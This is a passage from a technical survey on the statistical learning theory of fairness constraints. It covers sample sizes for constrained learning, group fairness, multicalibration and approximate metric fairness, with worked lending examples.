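With G = r = 1, δ = 0.05 and a = b = 0.05, this is 9,843 examples. The same argument without a constraint gives 8,897, so the constraint adds about 11 per cent. Reducing the permitted violation to 0.01 raises the number to about 246,000, even if the loss tolerance stays at 0.05.

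The required sample size grows slowly as more constraints of the same kind are added. With k constraints there are 2k + 2 ways to fail, so ln(4/δ) becomes ln((2k+2)/δ), and a hundred constraints need 14,764 examples.

The calculation assumes that each constraint is an average over the whole sample. But a constraint on the difference between groups uses a separate average for each group, and the smaller group may have far fewer than m examples. For constraints on pairs, η comes from the bounds in the previous section.

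### When the optimal loss jumps

A tightened learner competes only with predictors that meet a stricter limit, so we need to know how much that limit raises the lowest achievable loss. Let V(c) be the lowest true loss among predictors with U(h) ≤ c. Lowering c cannot reduce V, but may raise it abruptly. For predictors A and B, V is 0.1 when c is at least 0.05 and 0.5 for smaller c. With c = 0.05, the tightened learner's benchmark is therefore 0.5 even if η is tiny.

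For any finite class, V is a step function like this one. A jump matters only if it lies within the slack. If the limit in the example were 0.06 instead of 0.05, a tightened learner would find A once 2η fell below 0.01. The lender can't count on this because it doesn't know where the jumps are.

Jumps also occur in infinite classes. Rigollet and Tong combine two rules by a weighted vote, with weights that vary continuously. In lending terms, one rule rejects everyone, and the other approves applicants whose value of some feature x is at most 0.05, where x is uniform on [0,1] for both good borrowers and defaulters. The lender approves nobody if the rejecting rule has more than half the weight, and otherwise approves 5 per cent of each kind of applicant. If the lender may approve at most 5 per cent of defaulters, the best vote rejects 95 per cent of good borrowers. Under any lower cap, the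 lender has to reject all of them.

The jump disappears if the lender uses one of the two rules at random instead of taking a vote. Both error rates then change in proportion to the probability of using each rule.

### What a strictly feasible predictor buys

This idea works more generally. Suppose that the learner may return mixtures of predictors, which do not add to the Rademacher complexity, and that some h₀ satisfies the constraint with room to spare:

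U(h₀) ≤ c − ζ, for some ζ > 0

The existence of such a predictor is called Slater's condition. Consider the mixture that uses h* with probability 1 − q and h₀ with probability q. Its unfairness is at most (1 − q)·c + q·(c − ζ) = c − qζ. To meet a limit tightened by u, where u is at most ζ, we set q = u/ζ. The loss of the mixture is the weighted average of the two losses, so

V(c − u) ≤ V(c) + (u/ζ) · ( L(h₀) − L(h*) )

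In the example with A and B, the constant predictor B has ζ = 0.05 and a loss 0.4 higher than A's, so tightening the limit by u raises the optimal loss by at most 8u. For u = 0.001 this bound is 0.008, whereas without mixtures the loss would rise by 0.4. Mixtures also make V a convex function of the limit, so V is no steeper above c than below it, and loosening the limit by u lowers the optimal loss by at most 8u.

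The argument also works without randomisation if H, the loss and the constraint are all convex. Rigollet and Tong therefore replace the error rates with a convex loss. They bound the increase in loss from tightening the constraint by the largest possible loss times u/(ζ − u), and the mixing argument improves this factor slightly to u/ζ.

Their bound shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, but its constants are large. With ten base classifiers (including one that rejects everyone), a cap of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the hinge loss (a convex substitute for the error rate, with a maximum of 2 here), the theorem applies only once the sample contains about 307,000 defaulters. The bound is still vacuous at that size. Reducing the term for the loss added by tightening the constraint to 0.1 takes about 123 million defaulters.

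We can work out the cost of strict feasibility in the general bound too. Tightening the sample limit by 2G·R(H) + s makes the output truly feasible, and any fixed predictor whose true unfairness is at most c − 2G·R(H) − 2s passes with high probability. The excess loss over V(c) is then at most

( 1 + (L(h₀) − L(h*))/ζ ) · ( 2G·R(H) + 2s )

The required sample size is multiplied by the square of the first factor. If the margin is 0.05 and the loss difference is 0.4, as for A and B, the factor is 9, so the number of examples rises from 9,843 to about 797,000. Allowing no violation therefore requires about 80 times as many examples as allowing a violation of up to 0.05.

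A similar difference appears in constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent takes a series of actions to maximise one total reward while keeping another above a limit. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), if the agent may violate the limit slightly, the number of examples grows with the number of steps T as T³/ε², ignoring logarithms, which matches the lower bound for the unconstrained problem. If the agent may not violate the limit at all, the number grows as T⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the margin. This is larger by a factor of (T/ζ)², or 100 when the margin is a tenth of T. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) obtains its guarantee for small violations by lowering the required reward by a quarter of the tolerance, so that the optimal policy meets the lowered requirement on the sample.

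The dependence on 1/ζ² is unavoidable under strict feasibility, at least in a version of the problem with discounted rewards. For that version, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives a lower bound that matches its upper bound, including the factor of 1/ζ².

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, stress that the margin ζ generally depends on the population, so a sample size that relies on it does not hold for every distribution. For example, if a lender's constraint is an error rate of at most 0.2 in every group, the margin depends on how predictable repayment is. Rigollet and Tong note that the lender can verify its margin if the sample is large enough, because a predictor with Û(h) ≤ c − ζ − η has a true margin of at least ζ whenever uniform convergence holds. If the constraint is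 a limit c on the difference between groups' average scores, the lender needs no test, because a constant predictor has a margin of c in every population.

That margin shrinks with the limit. If c is 0.002 and the loss difference is still 0.4, tightening by 0.001 can increase the loss by 0.2. At c = 0, which requires exactly equal averages, no predictor is strictly feasible and the bound no longer applies. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) consider replacing an exact equality with a narrow band around it. This can restore strict feasibility, but they warn that the band's effect on the solution is hard to determine and that a very narrow band can make even a convex problem numerically unstable.

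## How many examples does fairness between groups require?

If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a sample of 10,000 people contains about 200 of its members, and only those 200 can be used to estimate how a predictor treats the group. The error in a group's average therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the number of its members in the sample, while the error in the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the whole sample's size.

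### Fairness as a difference of averages

Suppose that each loan record also states the borrower's group A, such as sex or ethnicity. The common definitions of group fairness limit how far a predictor's average in one group may be from its average over everyone:

Demographic parity: |E[h(x) | A = a] − E[h(x)]| ≤ c for every group a

Equalised odds: |E[h(x) | A = a, y] − E[h(x) | y]| ≤ c for every group a and both outcomes y

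Equal opportunity: the same as equalised odds, but only for y = 1

If h outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject", demographic parity limits differences in approval rates between groups, and equal opportunity limits those differences among people who repay. Equalised odds avoids two known flaws of demographic parity that Agarwal and colleagues note. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among men and approving women at random at the same rate, and a perfect predictor violates it whenever the groups repay at different rates.

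Some papers compare the groups with each other instead of with the overall average. For two groups, a group's distance from the overall average is the difference between the groups multiplied by the other group's share. Limiting each group's distance to c = 0.05 therefore allows the groups to differ by 0.10 if they are equal in size, but by only 0.051 if one is a 2 per cent minority.

### The smallest group sets the rate

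Once we know which records belong to group a, those n_a records are independent draws from the group's own distribution. The main theorem applies to them with n_a in place of m. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H, the group's sample average is within

2R(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n_a )

of its true average, where R(H) is now the complexity on n_a points from the group. The table gives the second term at δ = 0.05 for a lender with 10,000 loans, a 2 per cent minority and a default rate of 10 per cent.

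| Average over | Loans | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| The minority | 200 | 0.096 |
| Minority borrowers who repaid | 180 | 0.101 |
| Minority borrowers who defaulted | 20 | 0.304 |

The complexity term is also larger for the minority. For linear scores with complexity 1/√n on n points, the whole bound is 0.034 for all borrowers and 0.24 for the minority. To bring the minority's bound down to 0.034, the lender needs 10,000 minority borrowers, which takes 500,000 loans if it samples at random. Collecting 9,800 more minority records would give the same minority bound for the fairness estimate, but the lender would then have to reweight the records when it computes the overall loss.

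Could we avoid this by weighting each group's difference by the group's size? Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, object that a predictor could then meet the limit while treating a rare group arbitrarily badly. They prefer conditional averages and accept the larger samples. Their test of whether one fixed decision rule satisfies equalised odds exactly or violates it by at least α comes with a guarantee if the sample is larger than

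16 · ln(32/δ) / (α² · P)

where P is the probability of the rarest combination of group and outcome. For minority defaulters P is 0.002, so with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is about 5.2 million loans. The constants are generous. But with only 20 minority defaulters, an approval rate near one half has a standard deviation of 0.11, so 10,000 loans could not settle the question with any constants.

### Fairness as a game

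Agarwal and colleagues reduce the constrained problem to a series of ordinary classification problems. They write each constraint as a linear inequality in averages of the form E[g(x, A, y, h(x)) | event], where the event may depend on the group and the outcome but not on h. Demographic parity becomes two inequalities per group, one for approval rates that are too high and one for those that are too low.

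The learner may return a mixture Q of predictors. Write v_k(Q) for the amount by which Q exceeds the k-th limit on the sample, which is negative if Q is within the limit. With weights λ_k ≥ 0 that sum to at most B, the Lagrangian is

L(Q, λ) = (sample error rate of Q) + Σ λ_k · v_k(Q)

Now imagine a game in which one player picks Q to make L small and the other picks λ to make it large. If Q breaks a limit, the second player can put all the weight on that constraint, so a good Q has to respect the limits. The algorithm plays the game in rounds:

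1. Given the current weights, find the single predictor that minimises L.
2. Increase the weights of the constraints that this predictor breaks, using an exponential rule.
3. Average the predictors and the weights over all rounds so far, and stop when neither player could gain more than ν by deviating from these averages.

The first step is classification with adjusted costs, which many existing programs can do. Suppose the minority makes up 2% of the sample, its approval rate is too low, and the corresponding constraint has a weight of 0.01. The cost of approving a minority applicant then falls by 0.01/0.02 − 0.01 = 0.49, and the cost of approving anyone else rises by 0.01. The adjustments average to zero over the sample, but the adjustment for minority applicants is 49 times as large because each of them has more influence on their group's average.

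To state the guarantee, let

E(n) = 2R_n(H) + 2/√n + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where R_n(H) is the largest complexity that H has on any n points, with an absolute value inside the supremum. The sample limits for demographic parity are looser than the true ones by E(n_a) + E(m). If Q* is the best mixture that meets the true limits, then with high probability

error of Q ≤ error of Q* + 2E(m) + 2ν

unfairness of Q towards group a ≤ c + 2E(n_a) + 2E(m) + (1 + 2ν)/B

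The terms with E are statistical error, which mixing does not increase. The terms with ν and B come from optimisation. If Q exceeds a sample limit by v, putting weight B on that constraint adds Bv to L. Near equilibrium, the resulting value of L can exceed the error rate of a feasible mixture by at most 2ν. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so Bv ≤ 1 + 2ν.

More computation can make the optimisation terms as small as we like. For two groups, ν = 0.01 and B = 100, the theorem's upper bound is 2.6 billion rounds, but the algorithm measures its distance from equilibrium as it runs and may stop much sooner.

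More computation does not reduce the statistical terms. Suppose the lender with 200 minority borrowers among 10,000 uses a very simple class with R_n(H) = 1/√n. At an overall confidence of 95 per cent, the error rate is within 0.11 of the best possible, ignoring optimisation error, but the difference between the minority's approval rate and the overall rate may exceed its limit by as much as 0.90. This guarantee is nearly vacuous, because the difference can never be more than 0.98.

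Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on four datasets, using a quarter of each for testing:

- income records of 48,842 adults
- 7,918 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending
- 20,649 law students
- 60,420 people from a Dutch census

They set the slack by hand, at values from 0.001 to 0.1, instead of deriving it from the complexity. On the test data, almost every method they compared removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where errors rose the most. Their reduction generally matched or beat the alternatives. Reweighting the training data often left substantial disparity. Adjusting a trained classifier separately for each group removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors. Unlike the reduction, it also requires knowing each applicant's group at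 decision time.

These datasets are large and most of their groups are not tiny, so the good results don't contradict the weak guarantee for a group of 200. The rates have not changed in later work. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the reduction to any number of outcome classes, and its bound still has the full sample size in the loss term and the group sizes in the fairness term.

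### Average scores in place of decisions

Donini and colleagues generalise equal opportunity by limiting the difference between two groups' average losses among people who repaid. Their slack therefore depends on how many borrowers in each group repaid, and our lender's minority group has 180 such borrowers.

Minimising the error rate under a limit on approval rates is a non-convex problem. Replacing the error rate with the hinge loss and the approval rates with average scores makes it convex. For a linear score ⟨w, x⟩ and a limit of zero, the constraint requires w to be orthogonal to the difference between the two groups' average inputs among people who repaid. Removing one feature and adjusting the others before training enforces this, so any linear method will then satisfy the constraint on the sample.

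Two groups with the same average score can still have different approval rates. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0. Everyone in one group scores 0.1, while half of the other group score 1 and half score −0.8. Both groups average 0.1, but the lender approves all of the first group and half of the second. Donini and colleagues bound this gap in approval rates by half the sum, over the two groups, of the absolute difference between the average score and the average sign of the scores. In this example the bound is 0.5, which equals the actual gap. The lender can calculate the bound from the sample, and they report that it was small in their experiments.

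### Correcting the predictor afterwards

The complexity of H appears in the fairness bound because the learner searches all of H on the same sample used to measure fairness. Woodworth and colleagues avoid this dependence by splitting the sample in half. They run constrained ERM on one half to get a yes-or-no predictor. They then use the other half to choose, for each group, the probability of approving people the predictor accepts and the probability of approving those it rejects, which is only four numbers when there are two groups.

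The predictor is fixed before the second step, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in its estimated approval rate for each group. If that rate is r, and the lender approves accepted applicants with probability p and rejected ones with probability q, the corrected rate is pr + q(1 − r). An error in r changes the corrected rate by at most the same amount, whatever p and q are. Fairness on the sample therefore generalizes to the population for all possible corrections simultaneously, with no complexity term.

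For our lender, suppose that H contains the ten-feature approval rules, which have VC dimension 11, and that the constraint is equal opportunity. Constrained ERM on the full sample has 180 minority repayers, and the VC bound on the error in their approval rate is 0.79. The two-step method keeps only 90 of them for the second step, but its bound is 0.16. In general, for an excess loss of ε and unfairness of α, the number of examples it needs is proportional to

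( VC dimension/ε² + 1/α² ) / P

Woodworth and colleagues also construct classes for which the first step alone leaves unfairness that grows with the size of the class, so constrained ERM is statistically suboptimal here.

The first step still needs the fairness constraint. Suppose an applicant's group predicts repayment correctly 95 per cent of the time and another feature does so 90 per cent of the time. A learner that can use only one of them and ignores fairness will choose the group. Any correction based on that predictor can depend only on the group, so equalised odds forces it to treat everyone alike. If half of all applicants repay, the corrected predictor is wrong half the time. Using the other feature would have been fair, with an error rate of 10 per cent.

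The drawbacks are that the lender must know each applicant's group and may have to decide some cases at random. The first step is also computationally intractable for almost any interesting class.

For demographic parity, the correction doesn't even need to know who repaid. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, apply this to numerical predictions such as interest rates. They require, for example, that half of each group have a predicted rate of at most 8 per cent. Starting from any regression model, they adjust its output using N records without outcomes, and the expected violation is at most a constant times

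1/√N + K²/N

where K is the number of different values that the adjusted prediction can take. The constant depends on the share of the smallest group, but not on the original model. A lender could include applicants it had rejected, since it knows their features and group. The grid of predictions has to be coarse: with N = 10,000, both terms are 0.01 at K = 10, but the second is 1 at K = 100.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

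Data on other groups can also reduce the complexity term. Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, study a learner that fits one model to all groups by minimising a combination of their losses, such as the average or the maximum. The larger groups' samples rule out predictors that do very badly on them, however well those predictors fit the small group's sample. As with local Rademacher complexity, the bound then only has to cover the smaller class of predictors that the learner might plausibly choose.

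Cousins and colleagues have to fix this class without looking at the small group's sample, so they define it using the other groups' samples and the small group's true distribution. That distribution is unknown, so they use the data to construct a slightly larger class that contains the original class with high probability, and compute the larger class's complexity.

In a simulated regression with groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500 examples, restricting the class reduced the estimated complexity for the smallest group from 0.183 to 0.135. For the largest group, it fell only from 0.047 to 0.046. The confidence term stays the same because it depends only on the group's sample size. The result covers each group's loss, and therefore the difference between two groups' losses, but not the difference between their approval rates.

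Sharing a model has a disadvantage if the groups differ. In a second simulation, where the smallest group made up 5 per cent of the data, the shared model almost always had a lower test loss on the two smaller groups than models trained separately on each group. But at the largest sample size, when the smallest group had about 1,640 examples, that group's own model did better.

### Many overlapping groups

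A predictor can be fair to every listed group and very unfair to their intersections. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which race and sex are independent and each divides the population in half. A lender that approves exactly the black men and the white women has an approval rate of 50 per cent for each race and each sex, but rejects every black woman.

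We cannot protect every subgroup, because any imperfect predictor is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues protect only subgroups with simple descriptions, such as all combinations of d attributes. There are 2^d of these, so the union bound shows that on the order of d/ε² examples are enough to estimate one average for each subgroup to within ε. If there are infinitely many subgroups but their VC dimension is finite, the VC dimension replaces d in this bound.

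This small sample size depends on weighting subgroups by size. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's difference in approval rates by the subgroup's share of the population. With ten yes-or-no attributes, 10,000 loans and one fixed predictor, the union bound gives an error of at most 0.023 for all 1,024 size-weighted approval rates. But an average subgroup has only about ten members, and the bound for its own approval rate is 0.73. The weighted definition also protects small subgroups very little. Under a limit of 0.01 on the weighted difference, the approval rate of a 2 per cent subgroup may differ from the overall rate by 0.5. Woodworth and colleagues wanted to avoid such weak protection, but no definition both protects small subgroups strongly and requires only a small sample.

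Finding the worst-treated subgroup is also hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is computationally equivalent to a learning problem that is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. They used linear regression as a heuristic and, on a dataset about crime in US communities, learned classifiers that approximately equalised false positive rates across all subgroups defined by a linear rule on 18 attributes.

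### Multicalibration

A predictor is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the people it gives a score of 0.8 repay, and likewise for other scores. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a collection. It does not fit Agarwal and colleagues' framework because the event "the score is 0.8" depends on the predictor.

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, consider groups that make up at least a share γ of the population, and score bands that contain at least a share ψ of the group. For a finite class of predictors, the number of examples that keeps every such calibration error within ε of its sample value is at most of order

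ln( |Γ| · |H| / (δλ) ) / (ε² · γ · ψ)

where |Γ| is the number of groups and λ is the width of a score band. The product γψm is the expected number of examples in the smallest band the guarantee covers. With γ = 0.02 and ψ = 0.1, our lender has 20, as few as its minority defaulters. Shabat and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on ε, γ and ψ. For infinite classes, their upper bound has an additional factor of 1/ψ.

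Even with uniform convergence, the calibration errors may all be large. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a learner needs about 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to find a predictor whose calibration error is at most ε for every group. This holds if the number of groups may grow slowly as ε shrinks. A group's error is the sum of the calibration errors at each score, weighted by how often that score occurs in the group.

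A rough calculation shows where the third power comes from. If a predictor uses K scores equally often, the sampling error in each term of the sum is about 1/√(Km), so the K terms add up to about √(K/m). Calibration for the whole population needs only one score, the overall repayment rate, so about 1/ε² examples are enough. About 1/ε² are also enough for a fixed number of groups, since the learner can predict the average outcome for each combination of groups. The paper's lower bound uses a collection of groups that forces the learner to distinguish about 1/ε levels of risk. Setting K = 1/ε and √(K/m) = ε gives m = 1/ε³.

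The first algorithms to reach this rate had to randomise their predictions. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves it with a deterministic predictor, which always gives the same applicant the same score.

For a class of groups with VC dimension d, the best known methods use about 1/ε³ + d/ε² examples, but they must check the groups one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches the class only by calling an ERM program and uses about d/ε³ examples. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the ERM-based algorithm uses 800,000 examples and the earlier methods use 48,000. When d is at least about 1/ε and at most polynomial in 1/ε, no learner limited to a polynomial number of ERM calls can do substantially better than d/ε³.

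Okoroafor also shows that checking a predictor for multicalibration can be harder than learning a multicalibrated one. For some classes, a learner can use a fast ERM algorithm to find a multicalibrated predictor, but even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard.

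## Does fairness between similar individuals carry over from sample to population?

Fairness between similar individuals carries over approximately. If few pairs of people in the sample violate the fairness condition, then with high probability few pairs in the population violate a slightly looser version of it. But no sample can show that a predictor treats every pair fairly, because the sample may contain nobody from a small group that the predictor treats unfairly.

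### Similar people, similar predictions

Group fairness compares averages, so it promises little to any one applicant. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare people in pairs instead. They assume a metric d(x, x′), which measures how far apart two people are for the task at hand. It runs from 0 for people who should get the same treatment to 1 for people whom the lender may treat as differently as it likes. If h(x) is the probability that the lender approves x, then h is fair when

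|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for every two people x and x′

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 0.7 chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 0.6 and 0.8. The lender must then approve each applicant at random with the given probability. If it instead approved everyone above 0.5, applicants with probabilities of 0.499 and 0.501 would get opposite decisions, however small the distance between them.

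Any constant predictor is fair under any metric, so the lender always has fair predictors to choose from and can look for the one with the lowest loss. For a known set of people, Dwork and colleagues find it with a linear program that has a constraint for every pair. They also show that if we can match the members of two groups so that partners are t apart on average under the metric, the groups' average approval probabilities differ by at most t. If the metric puts the groups far apart, a fair predictor may treat them very differently.

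The linear program covers only the people included in it. Dwork and colleagues mention that extending a predictor from a subsample to everyone else is an additional challenge.

### A group the sample misses

Suppose that 1 applicant in 10,000 comes from a particular village, and that the metric puts the distance between any two applicants at 0. A predictor never approves villagers and approves everyone else with probability 0.8. A sample of 10,000 people contains no villagers with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. The predictor is perfectly fair on such a sample even though it is unfair to every villager in the population.

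A larger sample would probably include someone from the village, but it could still miss a smaller group. Rothblum and Yona use a similar absent subgroup to show that perfect fairness does not, in general, carry over to the population. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) likewise describes guaranteeing metric fairness from a sample as information-theoretically impossible. More computing power doesn't help, because the sample lacks the necessary information.

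The predictor treats most pairs of applicants fairly. Only 0.02 per cent of pairs include exactly one villager and so break the condition. We can estimate this share from a sample, even though a sample cannot rule out every exception.

### Approximate metric-fairness

Rothblum and Yona therefore allow some exceptions. A predictor is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if

P( |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ) ≤ α

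where x and x′ are independent draws from the population. The tolerance γ allows predictions to differ by slightly more than the distance, and α limits the share of pairs that exceed even that. This share is the average of a pairwise loss, which is 1 if the pair violates the inequality and 0 if not.

The definition doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any particular person, but it limits how many people can be wronged relative to many others. A person is wronged relative to another if their pair is a violation. Rothblum and Yona show that if α₁α₂ ≥ α, then at most a fraction α₁ of people are wronged relative to more than a fraction α₂ of the population.

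To prove it, let B be the set of people wronged relative to more than a fraction α₂ of the population, and suppose that B has a positive share of the population. Draw x and then x′. A violation occurs at least whenever x is in B and x′ is one of those relative to whom x is wronged, so

α ≥ P(x in B) · P(violation | x in B) > P(x in B) · α₂

Dividing by α₂ gives P(x in B) < α/α₂ ≤ α₁.

With α = 0.01, at most 10 per cent of applicants are treated unfairly relative to more than 10 per cent of the population, and at most 2 per cent relative to more than half. This holds for all groups at once, including those nobody listed. In the earlier fairness gerrymandering example, a lender approved exactly the black men and the white women. If all applicants are equal under the metric, half of all pairs violate the fairness condition, so any small α rules this lender out.

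Small groups can still be treated unfairly. A lender could reject everyone in a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population, approve everyone else, and still satisfy α = 0.01, because only 0.995 per cent of pairs contain exactly one member of the group.

A less obvious weakness is that the definition counts violations as a share of all pairs, most of which may not be similar. Suppose the metric sorts applicants into 200 equally large risk classes, with distance 0 within a class and 1 between classes. Only 0.5 per cent of pairs are in the same class, and no other pair can be a violation. Every predictor therefore satisfies α = 0.01, including one that tosses a coin once for each applicant and always approves those who got heads. The guarantee is useful only if α is well below the share of similar pairs.

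### From the sample to the population

Write U(h; γ) for the share of violations in the population at tolerance γ, and Û(h; γ) for the share in the sample. As with other pairwise losses, we use a matching, which gives n = ⌊m/2⌋ independent pairs. A pair is a violation if its excess is greater than γ, where

excess = |h(x) − h(x′)| − d(x, x′)

We start with the complexity of the class of excesses, which has one member for each h in H. The differences h(x) − h(x′) have complexity at most 2Rₙ(H). Taking absolute values doesn't increase this, by the contraction lemma, because the absolute value is Lipschitz with constant 1. Subtracting d(x, x′) changes nothing, as with any fixed function added to every member of a class. The complexity of the excesses is therefore at most 2Rₙ(H), whatever the metric. It need not even satisfy the triangle inequality. (Rothblum and Yona's version is 4Rₙ(H) + 2/√n,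 because they use looser rules for the last two steps.)

The violation loss is a step function of the excess. It jumps from 0 to 1 at γ, so the contraction lemma does not apply. Rothblum and Yona replace the step with a ramp of slope G:

ramp = 0 if the excess is at most γ

ramp = G · (excess − γ) if the excess is between γ and γ + 1/G

ramp = 1 if the excess is at least γ + 1/G

The ramp is Lipschitz with constant G, so the class of ramp losses has complexity at most 2G · Rₙ(H). By the main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's average ramp loss on the matching is within

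4G · Rₙ(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of its population average.

It remains to get back from the ramp to the step. The ramp is positive only if the excess is above γ, and it has reached 1 once the excess is γ + 1/G. For every pair, then,

step at γ + 1/G ≤ ramp ≤ step at γ

Rothblum and Yona's Proposition 2.18 prints the two steps the other way round, but its proof and the theorem that relies on it have them in this order. We use the left inequality in the population and the right one on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

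U(h; γ + 1/G) ≤ Û(h; γ) + 4G · Rₙ(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

So a predictor that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is approximately fair in the population, with a larger α and a tolerance of γ + 1/G.

For constrained ERM, the comparator must also pass the check on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality is again enough to show this, without a ramp or a change in γ.

### Choosing the slope

A steep ramp stays close to the step and keeps 1/G small, but it multiplies the complexity by a large G. Rothblum and Yona study linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, with w and x of length at most 1. For 5,000 pairs from 10,000 loans, the linear calculation for pairs gives the differences h(x) − h(x′) a complexity of at most 0.01. At δ = 0.05, the bound then adds 0.02G + 0.019 to the share of violations.

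| Slope G | Added to the tolerance γ | Added to the share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.82 |

The two additions both equal 0.15 at G ≈ 6.6. If G grows in proportion to m^(1/4), both shrink as m^(−1/4), much more slowly than the usual 1/√m.

G appears only in the proof. The lender counts violations at γ in its sample and doesn't need to train with a ramp, so it can read the result as a range of guarantees. For the guarantees in all five rows to hold at once, we divide δ by 5, which raises the sampling term from 0.019 to 0.023.

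These guarantees are weak. If a predictor has no violations in the sample at γ = 0.05 and G = 5, then at most 12 per cent of pairs in the population exceed their distance by more than 0.25. By the group interpretation, at most about 35 per cent of applicants are wronged relative to more than 35 per cent of the population. Rothblum and Yona's published constants give no guarantee here, because they add about 0.85G to the bound on the share of violations, which puts it above 1. Most of that term comes from multiplying Rₙ(H) by G before estimating it on the sample, which multiplies the estimation error too. Estimating the complexity of the ramp losses directly would avoid this.

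The ramp is unnecessary for linear predictors with few features. Whether a pair is a violation depends on two linear inequalities in the weights, one for each sign of h(x) − h(x′), so 5,000 pairs give 10,000 inequalities. With ten features, Sauer's lemma bounds the number of violation patterns as it would for a class of VC dimension 10 on 10,000 points. Massart's lemma and the sampling term then bound the gap by 0.20 with no change in γ, which is a better bound than the ramp gives with G = 10. With 1,000 features, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, while the ramp's bound is unchanged. The ramp is therefore most useful for kernels and other classes with many features.

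### Judgements in place of a metric

All of this assumes somebody has supplied the metric. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they expected it to be public and open to revision. They also called access to the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Rothblum and Yona reply that some fields already have metrics, such as credit scores and insurance risk scores. But if a lender takes its metric from a credit score, any bias in the score becomes part of the definition of fairness.

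*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) replaces the metric with people's judgments about pairs of individuals. For each pair, people say whether the two should get the same treatment, whether one should do at least as well as the other, or whether there should be no constraint. Metrics cannot express the one-sided answers because they are symmetric. The answers need not be consistent with one another, and different people may disagree.

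Let w(x, x′) be the fraction of respondents who think that x′ should do at least as well as x. The learner may use a mixture of yes-or-no predictors, and p(x) is the probability that the mixture approves x. The loss on the pair is

w(x, x′) · max( 0, p(x) − p(x′) − γ )

If half the respondents think that Bob should do at least as well as Alice, but Alice's chance of approval is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.5, then the gap of 0.3 exceeds γ = 0.1 by 0.2, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The constraint limits the average of this loss. Unlike approximate metric-fairness, it takes into account the size of each violation, so a few severe violations can count as much as many mild ones.

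Their proof that this loss generalises uses a covering argument, which replaces the infinite set of mixtures with a finite set that comes close to all of them:

1. Draw k predictors at random from a mixture and give them equal weight. By Hoeffding's inequality, the small mixture probably treats any given pair in the sample almost as the original does.
2. Take a union bound over all pairs in the sample. If k is of order ln(m)/ε², some choice of k predictors works for every pair at once.
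3. Add a ghost sample. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d produces at most (2em/d)^d patterns on the 2m people, and hence at most (2em/d)^(dk) small mixtures.
4. Take a union bound over these mixtures.

The number of people required grows as d/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, because k contains a factor of 1/ε². Jung and colleagues used this approach because the loss is not linear in the mixture's weights, so a bound for each predictor does not directly give a bound for mixtures.

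Rademacher complexity gives a better rate with less work. Mixtures have the same complexity as the original class, differences at most double it, and the loss is Lipschitz with constant 1 in p(x) − p(x′). With n independent pairs, the gap is therefore at most

4Rₙ(H) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

which requires only about d/ε² examples. No ramp is needed because the loss has no jump. For the ten-feature approval rules and 5,000 disjoint pairs, this bound is 0.37. With 10,000 people, the failure probability in Jung and colleagues' theorem is above 1 for every ε up to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

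They also tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of criminal defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the two should receive the same prediction of reoffending. The learner then minimised its error subject to that student's constraints. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, while others raised the error almost to what random guessing would give at the same level of fairness. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation. Among students who set about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points when predictions within a pair were allowed to differ by 0.3.

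The students imposed 1,432 constraints. The learner could reach the error rate of an unconstrained predictor while violating the average constraint by about 25 per cent. These results are all on the training data, so they don't test whether fairness carries over. Fifty pairs would be few for such a test, since Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 0.19 in one student's average loss even for one predictor fixed in advance. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the students were not people whom COMPAS affects.

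### Learning the metric
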